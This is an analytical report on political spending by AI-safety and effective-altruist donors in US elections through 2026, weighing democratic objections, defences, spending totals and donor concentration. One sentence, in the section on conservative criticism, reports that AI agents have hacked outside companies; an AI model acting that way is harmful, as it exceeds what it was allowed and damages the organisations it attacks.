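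The group is demographically narrow. A 2020 survey by the Centre for Effective Altruism, cited by MIT Technology Review, found that 71% of the community were male and 76% white. A 2024 survey cited by Forlini found almost the same figures, with an average age of 32.

Cremer and Kemp made the scholarly version of the argument in "Democratizing Risk". They said that the leading approach to studying human extinction depends on a moral outlook few people share, and that it mixes the question of how humanity might die out with that of what future would be best. They asked researchers to diversify the field and submit its policy recommendations to democratic judgment. Cremer later wrote that senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication because they feared it would offend funders. If so, money was already influencing which criticisms of the approach people could hear.

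The method is most open to challenge where evidence is thin. In global health, outsiders can check the numbers. Researchers later failed to reproduce the results of a 2004 study that helped make deworming one of GiveWell's top causes, although GiveWell still directed more than $12 million to deworming in 2022. Nobody can run a trial on human extinction, so its probability is somebody's judgment. Multiplying that probability by trillions of possible future people gives an enormous result for a wide range of guesses, so the people who make the guess in effect choose the priority.

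Farhad Ebrahimi, whose Chorus Foundation funds communities hurt by climate change to set their own priorities, told MIT Technology Review that the approach seemed "very 'benevolent dictator.'" Saunders-Hastings would call the worry paternalism, a relationship in which donors expect the people they help to defer to the donors' judgment of what is good for them. Longtermist giving is an unusual case because many of its intended beneficiaries do not exist yet and cannot object.

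The critics think it matters who decides, regardless of the results. An effective altruist who counts only results will find that puzzling, and data can't settle the disagreement. In 2018 MacAskill said that before recommending a shift in structures of power he would need an argument that opposing inequality in that way was "actually going to be the best thing to do". He was judging the democratic objection by whether acting on it would do the most good, which is the method the critics object to.

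Researchers can use data to check whether anyone overrode the public. The expert-rule argument relies mainly on the policy test, and it would be much weaker if voters shared the donors' priorities or could easily reject them. In Oregon in 2022, many locals found Flynn's focus on preventing pandemics and other disasters far-fetched, and they voted for someone else. The same year, Open Philanthropy's political arm and a group run by Bankman-Fried's brother spent more than $18 million trying to put a tax for pandemic research on California's ballot. Donors chose the proposal that voters would have decided on.

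By 2026 the donors' worry about AI was no longer unusual. Most Americans reported sharing it in the *Politico* poll, so it is hard to argue that the donors are imposing it. But people can believe in a danger and still rank it well below the price of housing, and a poll about the danger alone doesn't measure how they rank it.

This argument also applies to other donors guided by a grand theory, including investors who believe that faster technological progress is nearly always good. It does not apply to a company that gives only to protect its profits, because that company has no theory to impose. Critics who use the argument should say whether they would prefer that company's money. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis 2026) avoids the choice by claiming that the theory serves the donors' interests, and that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it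 justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Gifts that clearly cost the donors money or business would count against that claim.

### An unaccountable ideological machine

In September 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies called for slower development, and the Trump administration responded partly by attacking effective altruism. On 14 September President Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the post as part of an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military, and his under secretary Emil Michael called its ideology "dangerous".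 The adviser who wrote the White House memo against the Amodeis said the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", a reference to some members' interest in animal welfare.

The department had its own quarrel with Anthropic. Hegseth had designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic had sued.

*The $43 Billion Machine*, a report from the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, makes a more serious form of the charge. Its argument, without the insults, is that a few donors who share an ideology fund many think tanks and nonprofits that look independent of one another. The money often passes through intermediaries that hide its source. Some of it pays for fellowships that place like-minded people in Senate offices and federal agencies, where they help shape AI policy. Voters did not elect these people and often cannot see the connection.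 On this view, the apparent agreement among independent experts is one faction's project.

The group also puts the Democratic share of these donors' political giving at 99.8%, but that figure depends on whom it counts. The count includes Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, the co-founders of LinkedIn and Netflix, who are prominent Democratic donors. But it can't include Ryan Salame, Bankman-Fried's colleague at FTX, who gave more than $20 million in the 2022 elections, mostly to help Republicans. The charge of a hidden machine doesn't depend on the donors' partisan split, and is stronger without this figure.

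David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had already gone further in November 2025, when he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said effective altruist billionaires had funded with $1 billion (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture and has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with extinction from AI. She traced much of their money to a handful of donors and concluded that the movement is "top down". As evidence of the effect on opinion, Sacks noted that 83% of people in China think AI does more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans.

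His comparison is weak. Stanford's AI Index reported in 2025 that the same polling put Canada at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%, and donors focused on Washington are unlikely to have produced the same scepticism in both. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people feared cheating, bias and lost jobs from AI, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. That was a good reply in 2025, but it is weaker now that a majority also reports some fear of extinction. Since then, however, AI agents have hacked outside companies, and the heads of the leading laboratories have said publicly that they are worried. Polling alone cannot separate the effect of those events from the effect of the donors' money.

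The conservative charge relies on the visibility and policy tests. Proof that officials knew who was paying the experts they listened to would weaken it, as would frequent public disagreement among groups that share funders. Grants that required recipients to take a particular line would strengthen it. Kemp's account, in which funders select for ideas they find agreeable, falls somewhere between these kinds of evidence. It is uncomfortable for the network because he works in the field and has no interest in helping Trump.

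The objection to hidden, unaccountable money would also apply to the donors behind Build American AI and to donors on the right. CBS News' *Republicans spent years targeting progressive dark money* (2026) reported that Freedom 250, a group linked to Trump, spent tens of millions of dollars on celebrations of America's birthday without having to disclose its donors. The part of the charge about shrimp and future people applies only to effective altruists. It is an objection to their beliefs, and a democracy lets people with unusual beliefs try to win others over.

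Defenders of the movement reply that opponents of regulation are using culture-war rhetoric to discredit a broader anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation, a view Forlini reports. The timing supports this view, since the September attacks came within days of the executives' call for a slowdown. Trump also dismissed the fear itself as a hoax. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, says the attacks are made in bad faith. He cites a poll in which more than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about how fast AI is developing, and says the administration is out of step with the public. Singer is not neutral, because he helped launch the movement.

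This reply seems right about much of what officials said in September. It is less convincing against Sacks, who made his accusation ten months before the slowdown call, and it does not address the Bull Moose Project's request for disclosure of money that passes through nonprofits. Some Democrats dislike the movement too. One donor, who had invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". A charge made from a bad motive should be checked carefully, but it may still be true. The popularity of the donors' worry does not answer Reich either, because a billionaire who agrees with the majority still has a much larger say than anyone else in it.

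### Criticism from inside the movement

Effective altruists themselves disagreed about elections as soon as they began funding them. After Flynn lost, Daniel Eth, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, posted a long review of the race on the movement's forum. He was surprised that voters had not taken to a man who seemed "unusually selfless and intelligent, even for an EA". He mostly offered practical advice for future candidates, such as voting more regularly and spending more time in the district. He also warned that politics "might somewhat degrade our typical epistemics and rigor", meaning the honest reasoning on which the movement prides itself. In the 93 comments, some people favoured lobbying over campaigns, and others were frustrated that effective altruists were funding politics at all. Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism told MIT Technology Review that the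 community was split and that some members thought politics was too polarised to be useful.

Eth's worry implies that a movement that spends heavily on campaigns will become less worth listening to. Outsiders have reason to listen to effective altruists only if the movement follows the evidence, but campaigns reward loyalty and simple messages and punish public doubt. The harm would fall first on the movement, and the spending would not directly fail any of the four tests. But it could indirectly fail the policy test if officials kept trusting advice that had become partisan. Examples of AI-safety groups publicly criticising the candidates they fund would weaken the argument. The same reasoning applies to universities and scientific bodies that enter politics, but hardly to trade associations, which people don't expect to be impartial.

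Other criticism has concerned secrecy about donors. *Transformer*, a publication about AI, is edited by Shakeel Hashim, who used to run communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its article *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* accepts that a nonprofit may have no great need to name its donors while it educates the public, but objects to the secrecy when the nonprofit sends money to super PACs, whose donor lists then show only the name "Public First Action".

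*Transformer*'s "Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections" also reported that neither Public First nor Anthropic had disclosed the restriction on the company's first $20 million, even though many news outlets, including *Transformer*, had assumed the money would fund super PACs. This probably helped Public First, because Anthropic's fortune made the group look like a serious opponent for Leading the Future. Voters and candidates may have believed that this money was available for campaigns when it was not. That matters for the policy test as well as the visibility test, because legislators deciding how to vote respond to the money they think is coming.

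The complaint about secrecy would lose its force if Public First Action named its donors or kept anonymous money out of its super PACs. When *Transformer* reported on the restriction, federal filings showed only one transfer, of $50,000, to the Republican super PAC Defending Our Values. The same complaint would apply to any nonprofit on Leading the Future's side that passed on anonymous money. But AI-safety donors have a particular reason to be open. The law that Bores wrote requires large AI developers to publish their safety protocols, and people who support that requirement are in a weak position to defend keeping their own donations secret.

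## The case that the donors do not distort democracy

Few of the donors' defenders claim that a billionaire and a schoolteacher have an equal say in American politics. Some argue that paying for political speech wrongs nobody, and others argue that AI-safety money undoes harm the AI industry's money was already doing. Some of the donors partly agree with their critics but still donate.

### Paying to speak

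Citizens are free to try to persuade one another, alone or in groups, and persuading a whole congressional district takes money for advertisements, leaflets and staff. The reasoning behind Buckley v. Valeo, that a cap on spending is a cap on speech, is therefore a moral argument as well as a legal one, and someone could accept it in a country with no First Amendment. On this view, a donor who pays for advertisements about AI is doing what a volunteer does by knocking on doors, only on a larger scale, and voters can ignore both. Every cause has the same freedom, so Greg Brockman is as free to attack Alex Bores as Chris Larsen is to defend him.

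A lawyer at the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, took the argument further in *Book Review: Dark Money and Plutocrats United*, which the Federalist Society published in 2016. Responding to Richard Hasen, an election-law scholar who wants each voter to have roughly equal political power, the lawyer asked what "an undistorted and unskewed political process" would look like. The lawyer argued that no law or election result is correct in itself, so nobody can measure how far money has distorted politics. Officials would have to decide, and they would tend to find distortion wherever their opponents were winning. The lawyer also objected that Hasen would largely exempt the press from his proposed rules, which would leave newspaper owners with influence that other rich people had lost. The reviewer was not neutral, having won a case that Hasen's book criticises.

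This is a good objection to the outcome test, which requires estimating how a race would have gone without the money, but a weaker one to the visibility and equality tests. Anyone can check whether voters could find out who paid for an advertisement, or compare a $1 million gift with a $50 one, without deciding who should have won. The reviewer's remedy is a smaller government with fewer favours to hand out. AI-safety donors can't use that part of the argument, because they want the government to take on a new job, and new rules would give companies another reason to spend on politics.

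Every cause has the same legal right to buy political advertisements, but using that right takes money. Ten people accounted for 7% of political spending in 2018, according to the Prindle Institute. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, sorted the people trying to shape AI policy into six groups and found that only three of them spent substantial sums on the 2026 midterms. The AI ethics group spent nothing. AI-safety donors did not cause this disparity, but a voter who worries more about biased algorithms than about extinction is far less able to use that right than Dustin Moskovitz.

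Defenders also appeal to freedom of association, the right to pool money with people who agree with you. Guardrails Alliance, an AI-safety group that raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and nonprofit, draws on technology workers and teachers' unions. The argument fits it better than it fits Sam Bankman-Fried's 2022 committee, which mostly spent his own money.

If spending is speech, the donor is a speaker, and Levine concludes in *making big donors part of the political debate* that the public may hold donors to account for their motives and goals. The speech defence therefore covers Dario Amodei's disclosed gift better than the anonymous money that Public First Action passes to its super PACs. Defenders of anonymity reply that exposure can silence unpopular speakers. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1958, when it stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP,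 the civil rights organisation. The risk to AI-safety donors is real but milder than the violence that NAACP members in Alabama risked. In *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a contributor to an online forum warned that a public gift to one party can make it harder to get a government job under the other.

### Money to oppose money

Other defenders argue less from rights than from the AI industry's earlier spending. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026), and by April 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). These defenders argue that such a sum frightens candidates who would like to regulate AI into silence, so voters lose the chance to choose one. Money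 on the other side assures candidates that they will have help if the industry attacks them, which on this account removes an existing distortion.

Jacob Eliosoff told Curi that he did not want a repeat of 2024, when he thought the crypto industry's money had an outsized influence on most candidates' positions. Other donors told her that they cared more about industry money silencing candidates than about party or particular policies. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000 to Public First's super PAC because the AI industry's spending worried him. "I want to counteract as much of that as I can," he told Transformer.

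*Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*, published in October 2025 by Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten many effective altruists read, describes how political spending can make politicians afraid to oppose donors. In 2024 the crypto super PAC Fairshake spent $10 million on advertisements against Katie Porter, a congresswoman and crypto critic who was running for the Senate in California. Porter came third. Nobody can prove that the money beat her, but other politicians could take her defeat as a warning. The episode also weakens the defence of political spending as speech, because the advertisements did not mention crypto and so never put the donors' argument to voters. The same objection applies to AI-safety donors who pay for advertisements about something other than AI.

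Candidates' silence is hard to document, but after the primaries of 23 June, Axios reported in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that candidates who wanted regulation were "far from silenced". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, pointed out that Bores had been polling in single digits before the super PAC Leading the Future got involved, so its attacks may have helped make him a contender. By October Leading the Future had spent $200,000 supporting a congressman who co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

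Defenders can reply that candidates spoke up because they expected help. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, instead wrote that voters overwhelmingly wanted regulation and that "no amount of PAC money can overcome that". If they are right, many candidates would have spoken up anyway, and much of the money spent to counter the industry was unnecessary. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to find candidates whom the industry threatened but AI-safety donors did not help. Candidates may also come to fear industry money less. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, thinks crypto's leverage in Congress comes largely from lawmakers' belief that its PACs are dominant, and about half of the crypto PAC Fairshake's 2026 spending backed losers.

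Money given as a counterweight should stop growing once it matches the other side's spending. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in his race, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Over the whole cycle, by Gage's count, AI-focused super PACs spent $27.9 million on the industry's side and $44.4 million on the other. The larger figure includes committees that mainly oppose the industry's power and say less about catastrophe, but the industry's side clearly spent less.

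For much of the year, donors could fairly say that they had to prepare for what the industry threatened to spend. In June, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), well short of the $140 million that Leading the Future's network had announced. By October this argument was much weaker. Leading the Future had received no new donations in the third quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff objected. Public First still gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California legislator and longtime advocate of AI safety. Curi wrote that safety advocates saw "an opportunity to fill the void". The speech defence may justify spending to fill a void, but the counterweight argument does not, because it depends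 on there being opposing money.

Taken literally, the argument also permits an endless spending race, since each side can call its next gift a reply to the other's last one. This has already begun. Eliosoff started giving because of Leading the Future, and Public First's organisers credited their fundraising to a backlash against pro-AI super PACs. After the midterms, Leading the Future announced "a multi-cycle effort" and said that 2028 would show "who actually cares".

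Game theorists study this kind of escalation with the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay. Suppose you bid 90 cents and a rival bids 95. You lose 90 cents if you stop, but you break even if you bid a dollar and win. Your rival then stands to lose 95 cents, but would lose only five by winning with a bid of $1.05. Both of you can end up bidding more than a dollar. Campaign donors are in a similar position because the losing side gets no refund.

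Opposing donors could reduce total spending if a credible threat to keep spending persuades their rivals not to start. The retreat of Leading the Future's donors is consistent with this, but the anger of OpenAI's staff explains it at least as well. But opposing money can frighten candidates too. Gage puts Guardrails Alliance and another new committee, Tomorrow Together, in the "punish lane" because they attack candidates they see as too close to the AI industry. A candidate who sincerely thinks strict rules would delay useful technology now has a reason to say so less often.

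The counterweight argument does not fit 2022. When Bankman-Fried's committee backed Carrick Flynn, Leading the Future was three years away and no AI industry super PAC was threatening candidates. Bankman-Fried's own money came from crypto, so by Eliosoff's reasoning about 2024 he looks more like the problem than the remedy. His spending did not help later donors either. Alexander thinks FTX's collapse destroyed the political infrastructure its people had begun to build and "poisoned the well for future efforts". Anyone defending the Flynn money therefore has to defend it as advocacy for a cause.

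Even in 2026, opposing money gave voters only a narrow choice. Molly White told Michigan Public, for *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". That oversimplifies the donors, since some of those opposing Leading the Future work at OpenAI. But it does point to a limit of the argument, because two well-funded camps can still leave out whatever neither wants to discuss. The argument also does not answer the equality objection, since a teacher outspent by one group of millionaires gains no influence when another group starts spending.

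### Less than Americans spend on almonds

In *Too Much Dark Money In Almonds*, a 2019 post on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, Alexander asked why there was so little money in politics. He noted that candidates, parties and outside groups had spent about $5 billion on the 2018 elections. With $3.5 billion for lobbying and about $500 million for think tanks, the total was $9 billion, while the almond industry, by his figures, earned $12 billion a year. Exxon Mobil, with annual revenue of $280 billion, reported spending only about $1 million per election cycle.

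Alexander discussed two explanations for why political spending is so low. The political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere and his colleagues had argued that companies spend little because money does little to help a candidate win and buys little from the winner. Alexander found this plausible for elections but harder to believe of lobbying and the media. His own explanation was that donors cannot coordinate. Someone who spends $2 on almonds gets $2 worth of almonds, but giving $2 to Bernie Sanders achieves nothing unless millions of others give too.

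A defender of AI-safety giving can build on Ansolabehere's view that political money is scarce and buys little. If that is right, a few tens of millions of dollars lets donors who have thought hard about AI add an argument to the debate without controlling it. Alexander did not draw that conclusion, and said in the same essay that he did not want more money in politics.

The comparison with almonds does not show how unevenly donors spend. Even when the national total is small, one donor can account for a very large share of the spending in a particular race. If the $5 billion had been divided equally among the 470 House and Senate seats at stake in 2018, each race would have received about $10.6 million for all its candidates, in the primary and general election combined. Bankman-Fried's committee spent slightly more than that on one candidate in one House primary.

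The defence that money barely affects politics also conflicts with the counterweight argument. If it is right, Leading the Future was not much of a threat and nobody needed to oppose it, but if that group's money could silence candidates, AI-safety money is powerful too. A defender can reconcile the two arguments by saying that campaign money changes few votes but scares many politicians, who overestimate what it can do. This position is coherent and close to White's account of crypto, but anyone who holds it must accept that the money affects policy.

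By October 2025 Alexander had come to see the small sums spent on American politics as a danger, because they meant that "one or two billionaires willing to go all-in can distort the national ...". He thought Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm had shown this with crypto and was about to try again with AI. But he thought the low cost also made it possible to fight back. If a thousand effective altruists each gave $7,000 directly to candidates, they would contribute $7 million in hard money, about as much as any cause can raise.

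Alexander meant this as encouragement, but it strengthens the equality objection. If a thousand people can match the best-organised interests in the country, each of them has far more influence than an ordinary voter. He pointed out that a $25 gift to Sanders went only 1/280th as far as a maximum gift.

### Giving with misgivings

Moskovitz and Cari Tuna raised the democratic objection themselves when they began funding campaigns. In September 2016 they pledged $20 million to help defeat Donald Trump and other Republicans. In an essay explaining the pledge, "Compelled to Act", they wrote that they had reservations about "anyone using large amounts of money to influence elections". But they believed in doing as much good as they could, which meant using the tools available to them, and they added that others could use the same tools. Quartz's *Facebook's cofounder is donating $20 million to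 fight Donald Trump* (2016) describes the pledge as the couple's first active effort to fund a party.

This is reasonable in principle. Someone who wants a rule changed need not follow the new rule alone while opponents use the old one, just as a person who favours higher taxes may still claim today's deductions. The couple also saw the election as exceptional. They called it a referendum on "who we want to be" and thought Trump's positions, especially on immigration, would hurt both citizens and foreigners.

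The couple supported Hillary Clinton because they thought her side was right, and they could not have claimed to be a counterweight to Trump's money. According to Mount (2016), in *Facebook's Co-Founder Just Pledged $20 Million to Defeat Donald Trump*, Clinton's campaign and its allied groups had already raised more than $435 million, against $160 million on Trump's side.

Their reluctance did not lead them to give less. Moskovitz later said he regretted getting involved so late in 2016, according to Puck, a publication that covers political donors. Four years later he spent more than $50 million to help elect Joe Biden, and Puck's reporter heard that the true figure, with undisclosed gifts, was about twice that. In February 2024 Moskovitz met Biden at a San Francisco hotel, ostensibly to discuss AI safety, and shortly afterwards the couple gave Biden's campaign effort at least $929,000.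 Nothing in that account suggests a trade. But the equality objection concerns this kind of access, a private conversation with a president about one's chosen cause, and Moskovitz's scruples do not make it more widely available. His scruples would matter more if they led him to limit his giving or to support rules that would bind him along with everyone else.

Jeff Kaufman, a much smaller donor, changed his mind slowly. He and his wife, Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism, had not given to a campaign since college when they donated to Flynn in 2022. Flynn lost, "and not for lack of funding", Kaufman wrote in *Coming Around To Political Donations* (2026) on his blog, jefftk. He concluded that donors should find out early whether a candidate appeals to voters, and that having won local office is a good sign. In late 2025 he read an analysis by Eric Neyman, whose working group ranks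 political donations by how much they might improve the long-term future. He talked briefly with Bores, who had already won a seat in the state legislature, and gave to him and later to several others, mostly Democrats.

By June 2026 Kaufman had decided to make political donations his main form of giving. Legal caps prevent a billionaire from giving a candidate more than he can, and most charitable money cannot go to candidates at all. That includes much of what Anthropic's employees are likely to give, because it sits in donor-advised funds, accounts whose money is already committed to charity. He reasoned that his money could therefore fill a gap that much richer donors could not. He felt "pretty mixed" about the decision and found it "kind of depressing" to move further from helping the world's poorest people.

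Kaufman's giving is the easiest to defend of any in this dispute. The law caps each gift and requires it to be disclosed under his name, and a candidate who lost his support would lose only a few thousand dollars. Such giving is still unequal, because few households can give thousands of dollars to several candidates. When donors follow a shared ranking, their separate gifts also work somewhat like a bloc, often in districts where they do not live. But giving this way is an old practice in American politics, and voters can see the gifts in the public record.

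### Whether to spend on campaigns at all

Many of the donors' disagreements are about whether campaign money works. One contributor to the effective altruism forum wrote *Stop donating to AI safety research*, urging donors to move their money from well-funded research charities to political advocacy, even if they lost their tax deductions. Others on the forum want to keep politics out. When a reader posted an appeal to support Biden in 2024, other users voted it down, and one guessed they were trying to discourage politicisation. Guardrails Alliance has upset some Democrats by opposing members of their party. These Democrats warn that this could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI.

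The industry's donors have also had doubts. Ron Conway, an investor who gave to Leading the Future's network, regretted the donation by October, according to Jay Carney, who works for him. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

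## How much money there is and how few people give it

Dustin Moskovitz gave $51 million in the 2024 elections, more than the $48 million that all AI-safety groups and donors together had spent on the 2026 elections by mid-October. The 2024 figure comes from Meyers's *Elon Musk Tops List of 2024 Political Donors*, which draws on a ranking by OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles campaign-finance records. The 2026 figure comes from an analysis shared with Curi, who does not say who compiled it.

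### The sums since 2016

| Election cycle | Donor | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $20 million | Pledge made that September |
| 2020 | Moskovitz | Over $50 million | Gifts to help elect Joe Biden |
| 2020 | Sam Bankman-Fried | $5 million | One gift to a Democratic committee |
| 2022 | Bankman-Fried | $23 million | Gifts to one committee, up to 30 June |
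| 2024 | Moskovitz | $51 million | Disclosed federal gifts |
| 2026 | AI-safety groups and individual donors | $48 million | Spending up to mid-October |

The total of this column would overstate AI-safety money, because some donors gave mainly for other reasons. Moskovitz gave mainly to defeat Donald Trump and elect Democrats. In the last weeks of the 2020 campaign he supplied at least $22 million of the $66 million that reached Future Forward, a pro-Biden super PAC, according to Fox Business' *Facebook co-founder helps bankroll Silicon Valley anti-Trump ad blitz*. Bankman-Fried's 2022 committee, Protect Our Future, said its purpose was to prevent pandemics. The 2026 cycle is the first in the table in which donors gave tens of millions mainly because of AI.

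The table is also incomplete. Public records miss money that passes through nonprofits. Meyers notes that George Soros did not appear among the top 100 donors of 2023–24, although a nonprofit he funds gave $60 million to a super PAC. Puck's reporting on 2020 suggests that Moskovitz's totals may be too low for the same reason. Bankman-Fried's 2022 entry covers only half a year and one committee.

Even so, the biggest donors in American politics give far more. Elon Musk gave more than $291 million in the 2024 cycle, nearly six times as much as Moskovitz. Five other donors or couples gave at least $100 million each, and all six supported Republicans. Moskovitz ranked second among donors to Democrats, behind Michael Bloomberg, who gave $64 million. The crypto industry spent more than $130 million on the same elections, according to Molly White's *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows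 crypto into politics*. The crypto super PAC Fairshake alone spent $200 million, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026). By either figure, crypto in 2024 far outspent the AI-safety side in 2026.

PACs raised a total of $15.7 billion in the 2024 cycle. Moskovitz's gifts equal about 0.3% of that and Musk's about 1.9%. The true shares are somewhat higher because the total counts some money more than once when PACs pass it to each other. National percentages also don't show how narrowly the AI donors targeted their money. Sledge found that the Public First and Leading the Future networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, 42% of it on the race involving Alex Bores.

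### Why the 2026 totals disagree

Published or easily derived totals for AI money in the 2026 elections range from $26 million to $237 million. The highest comes from *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) by Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies. The lowest is the sum of the independent expenditures that Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists for the three Public First super PACs. Transformer has a stake in the subject because Coefficient Giving is its main funder, but the tracker copies its data automatically from FEC filings.

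| Total | Source | Up to | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $26.4 million | Transformer | 1 December | Spending by Public First's super PACs |
| $44.4 million | Gage | 6 November | Spending by all super PACs that want stricter rules or oppose the industry |
| $48 million | Curi | Mid-October | Spending by AI-safety groups and individual donors |
| $72.3 million | Gage | 6 November | Spending by AI super PACs on both sides |
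| $79 million | Stan | 5 November | The same, from Molly White's tracker |
| $80 million | Axios | 30 June | Money Public First Action says it raised, for any purpose |
| $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | 29 September | Gifts from AI companies and their leaders to both sides' super PACs and nonprofits |
| $237 million | Tech Oversight Project | 12 June | Money raised by 17 committees |

Most of the disagreement comes from mixing money raised with money spent. Public First Action raised $80 million, which it can spend on lobbying or issue advertisements, or save. By 30 September it had passed about $24 million to its super PACs. The $80 million included only the first of Anthropic's two $20 million gifts, so if the June figure is right, the nonprofit's total has since reached at least $100 million.

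The $44.4 million figure is higher than the $26.4 million figure because it includes more groups, among them allies such as Chris Larsen's committee, and Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which focus less on catastrophe. Curi's higher figure ends three weeks earlier but includes researchers' gifts to campaigns. A fair estimate for the donor network is between $26 million and $48 million, and larger figures include other money.

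White's and Transformer's figures also conflict on Leading the Future. Citation Needed (2026), White's publication, puts its network's spending at $37.6 million, but the figure Gage takes from Transformer is only $27.9 million and is supposed to cover the whole industry side. For one Senate race in South Carolina, Gage found $3.2 million in the FEC's records and $4.8 million in press reports. White's total looks more accurate, because Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million on primaries by the end of June and then, according to Stan, about $10 million on the general election. If so, the AI-safety side outspent the industry by less than Gage's figures suggest.

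Leading the Future's fundraising announcements are harder to check. In early 2026 it said that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (NOTUS 2026). But FEC filings show that the main super PAC had raised only about $50 million by then. The other $75 million presumably went to affiliates that don't have to report their donors, unless some of it had been promised but not paid. Greg Brockman did later withdraw a planned gift of $25 million.

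Meta's money is largely missing from these counts of federal spending because trackers built on FEC data don't include money spent on state elections. In February, Axios reported that the company had put $45 million into a committee that fights state AI bills and was putting another $65 million into two more, one for each party. The total of $110 million is more than every AI super PAC in White's count spent on Congress.

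### How few people give

Bankman-Fried supplied $23 million (82%) of the $28 million that Protect Our Future had raised by 30 June 2022, according to FactCheck.org's *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022). Nishad Singh, an engineer at FTX, gave another $1 million, which brings the two men's share to 86%.

A single donor's share is a crude measure of concentration when several people give equally large sums. Economists who study monopolies square each firm's share of a market, add up the squares and divide one by the total. The same calculation for donors gives the number of equal donors who would produce the same concentration. The result is four if four people each give a quarter of the money, and about 1.5 for Protect Our Future.

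Leading the Future's super PAC had raised $75.54 million by 31 March 2026, and $75 million of that, over 99%, came in equal amounts from three households. According to Transformer, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each. The fourth-largest disclosed donor, the AI company Perplexity, gave $100,000.

Public First takes an extra step, because its super PACs pass money to one another. They reported raising $34.1 million in total by 30 September:

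- Jobs and Democracy PAC, which works in Democratic races, raised $20.74 million.
- Defending Our Values, its Republican counterpart, raised $8.41 million.
- The lead committee, Public First, raised $4.91 million and sent $4.35 million of it to the other two.

Subtracting the transfers leaves $29.7 million of outside money. Public First Action supplied $24.3 million of this, or 82%, the same share as Bankman-Fried's. The similarity may be superficial, because Public First Action is a nonprofit that could have thousands of donors or only a few, and it does not have to publish their names.

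Transformer names 16 individuals who gave the three super PACs a total of about $4.3 million. Seven people gave 95% of that. Five of the seven worked at Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and Peter Lofgren, a member of its technical staff, who gave slightly more. By the same measure, this is equivalent to about six equal donors. The disclosed part of Public First's money is less concentrated than Leading the Future's or Bankman-Fried's, but it still comes from a small group.

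The spending was narrow too. Transformer shows that Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15 million of its $18.5 million on Bores.

### Gifts from AI company staff

Employees of AI companies also give hard money. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations totaling more than $880,000, and OpenAI employees had made 162 totaling more than $300,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The average Anthropic donor gave more than $12,500, which implies about 70 donors. The median donor gave $6,500, and the median gift was $3,500, the legal limit per candidate per election.

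The average is so far above the median because a few people gave to many candidates. Anthropic's three biggest givers contributed about $285,000, nearly a third of the total. These figures rely on the employer each donor lists on a form, which is sometimes wrong. For example, $17,500 of gifts were listed under OpenAI although the donor had left for Anthropic in 2024.

Transformer's page for Anthropic lists 47 employees who gave a total of $263,000 to Bores's campaign. Matching that total would take 5,260 teachers giving $50 each. Thirty of the employees (64%) gave the $7,000 maximum, and all but three gave at least $3,500. However, half of each $7,000 was for a general election that Bores never reached, so his campaign would normally have had to refund $105,000.

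Many of the same people gave to Scott Wiener, the California legislator. By Pho and Waldron's count, 34 Anthropic employees had given him about $200,000 by June 2026, and 17 OpenAI employees had given him $93,000.

Anthropic employees also fund the company's political action committee, AnthroPAC, which had collected about $360,000. About 50 of them had given the $5,000 annual maximum. Another two dozen had each given $2,080 in five payments, and at that rate would reach $4,992 after twelve payments.

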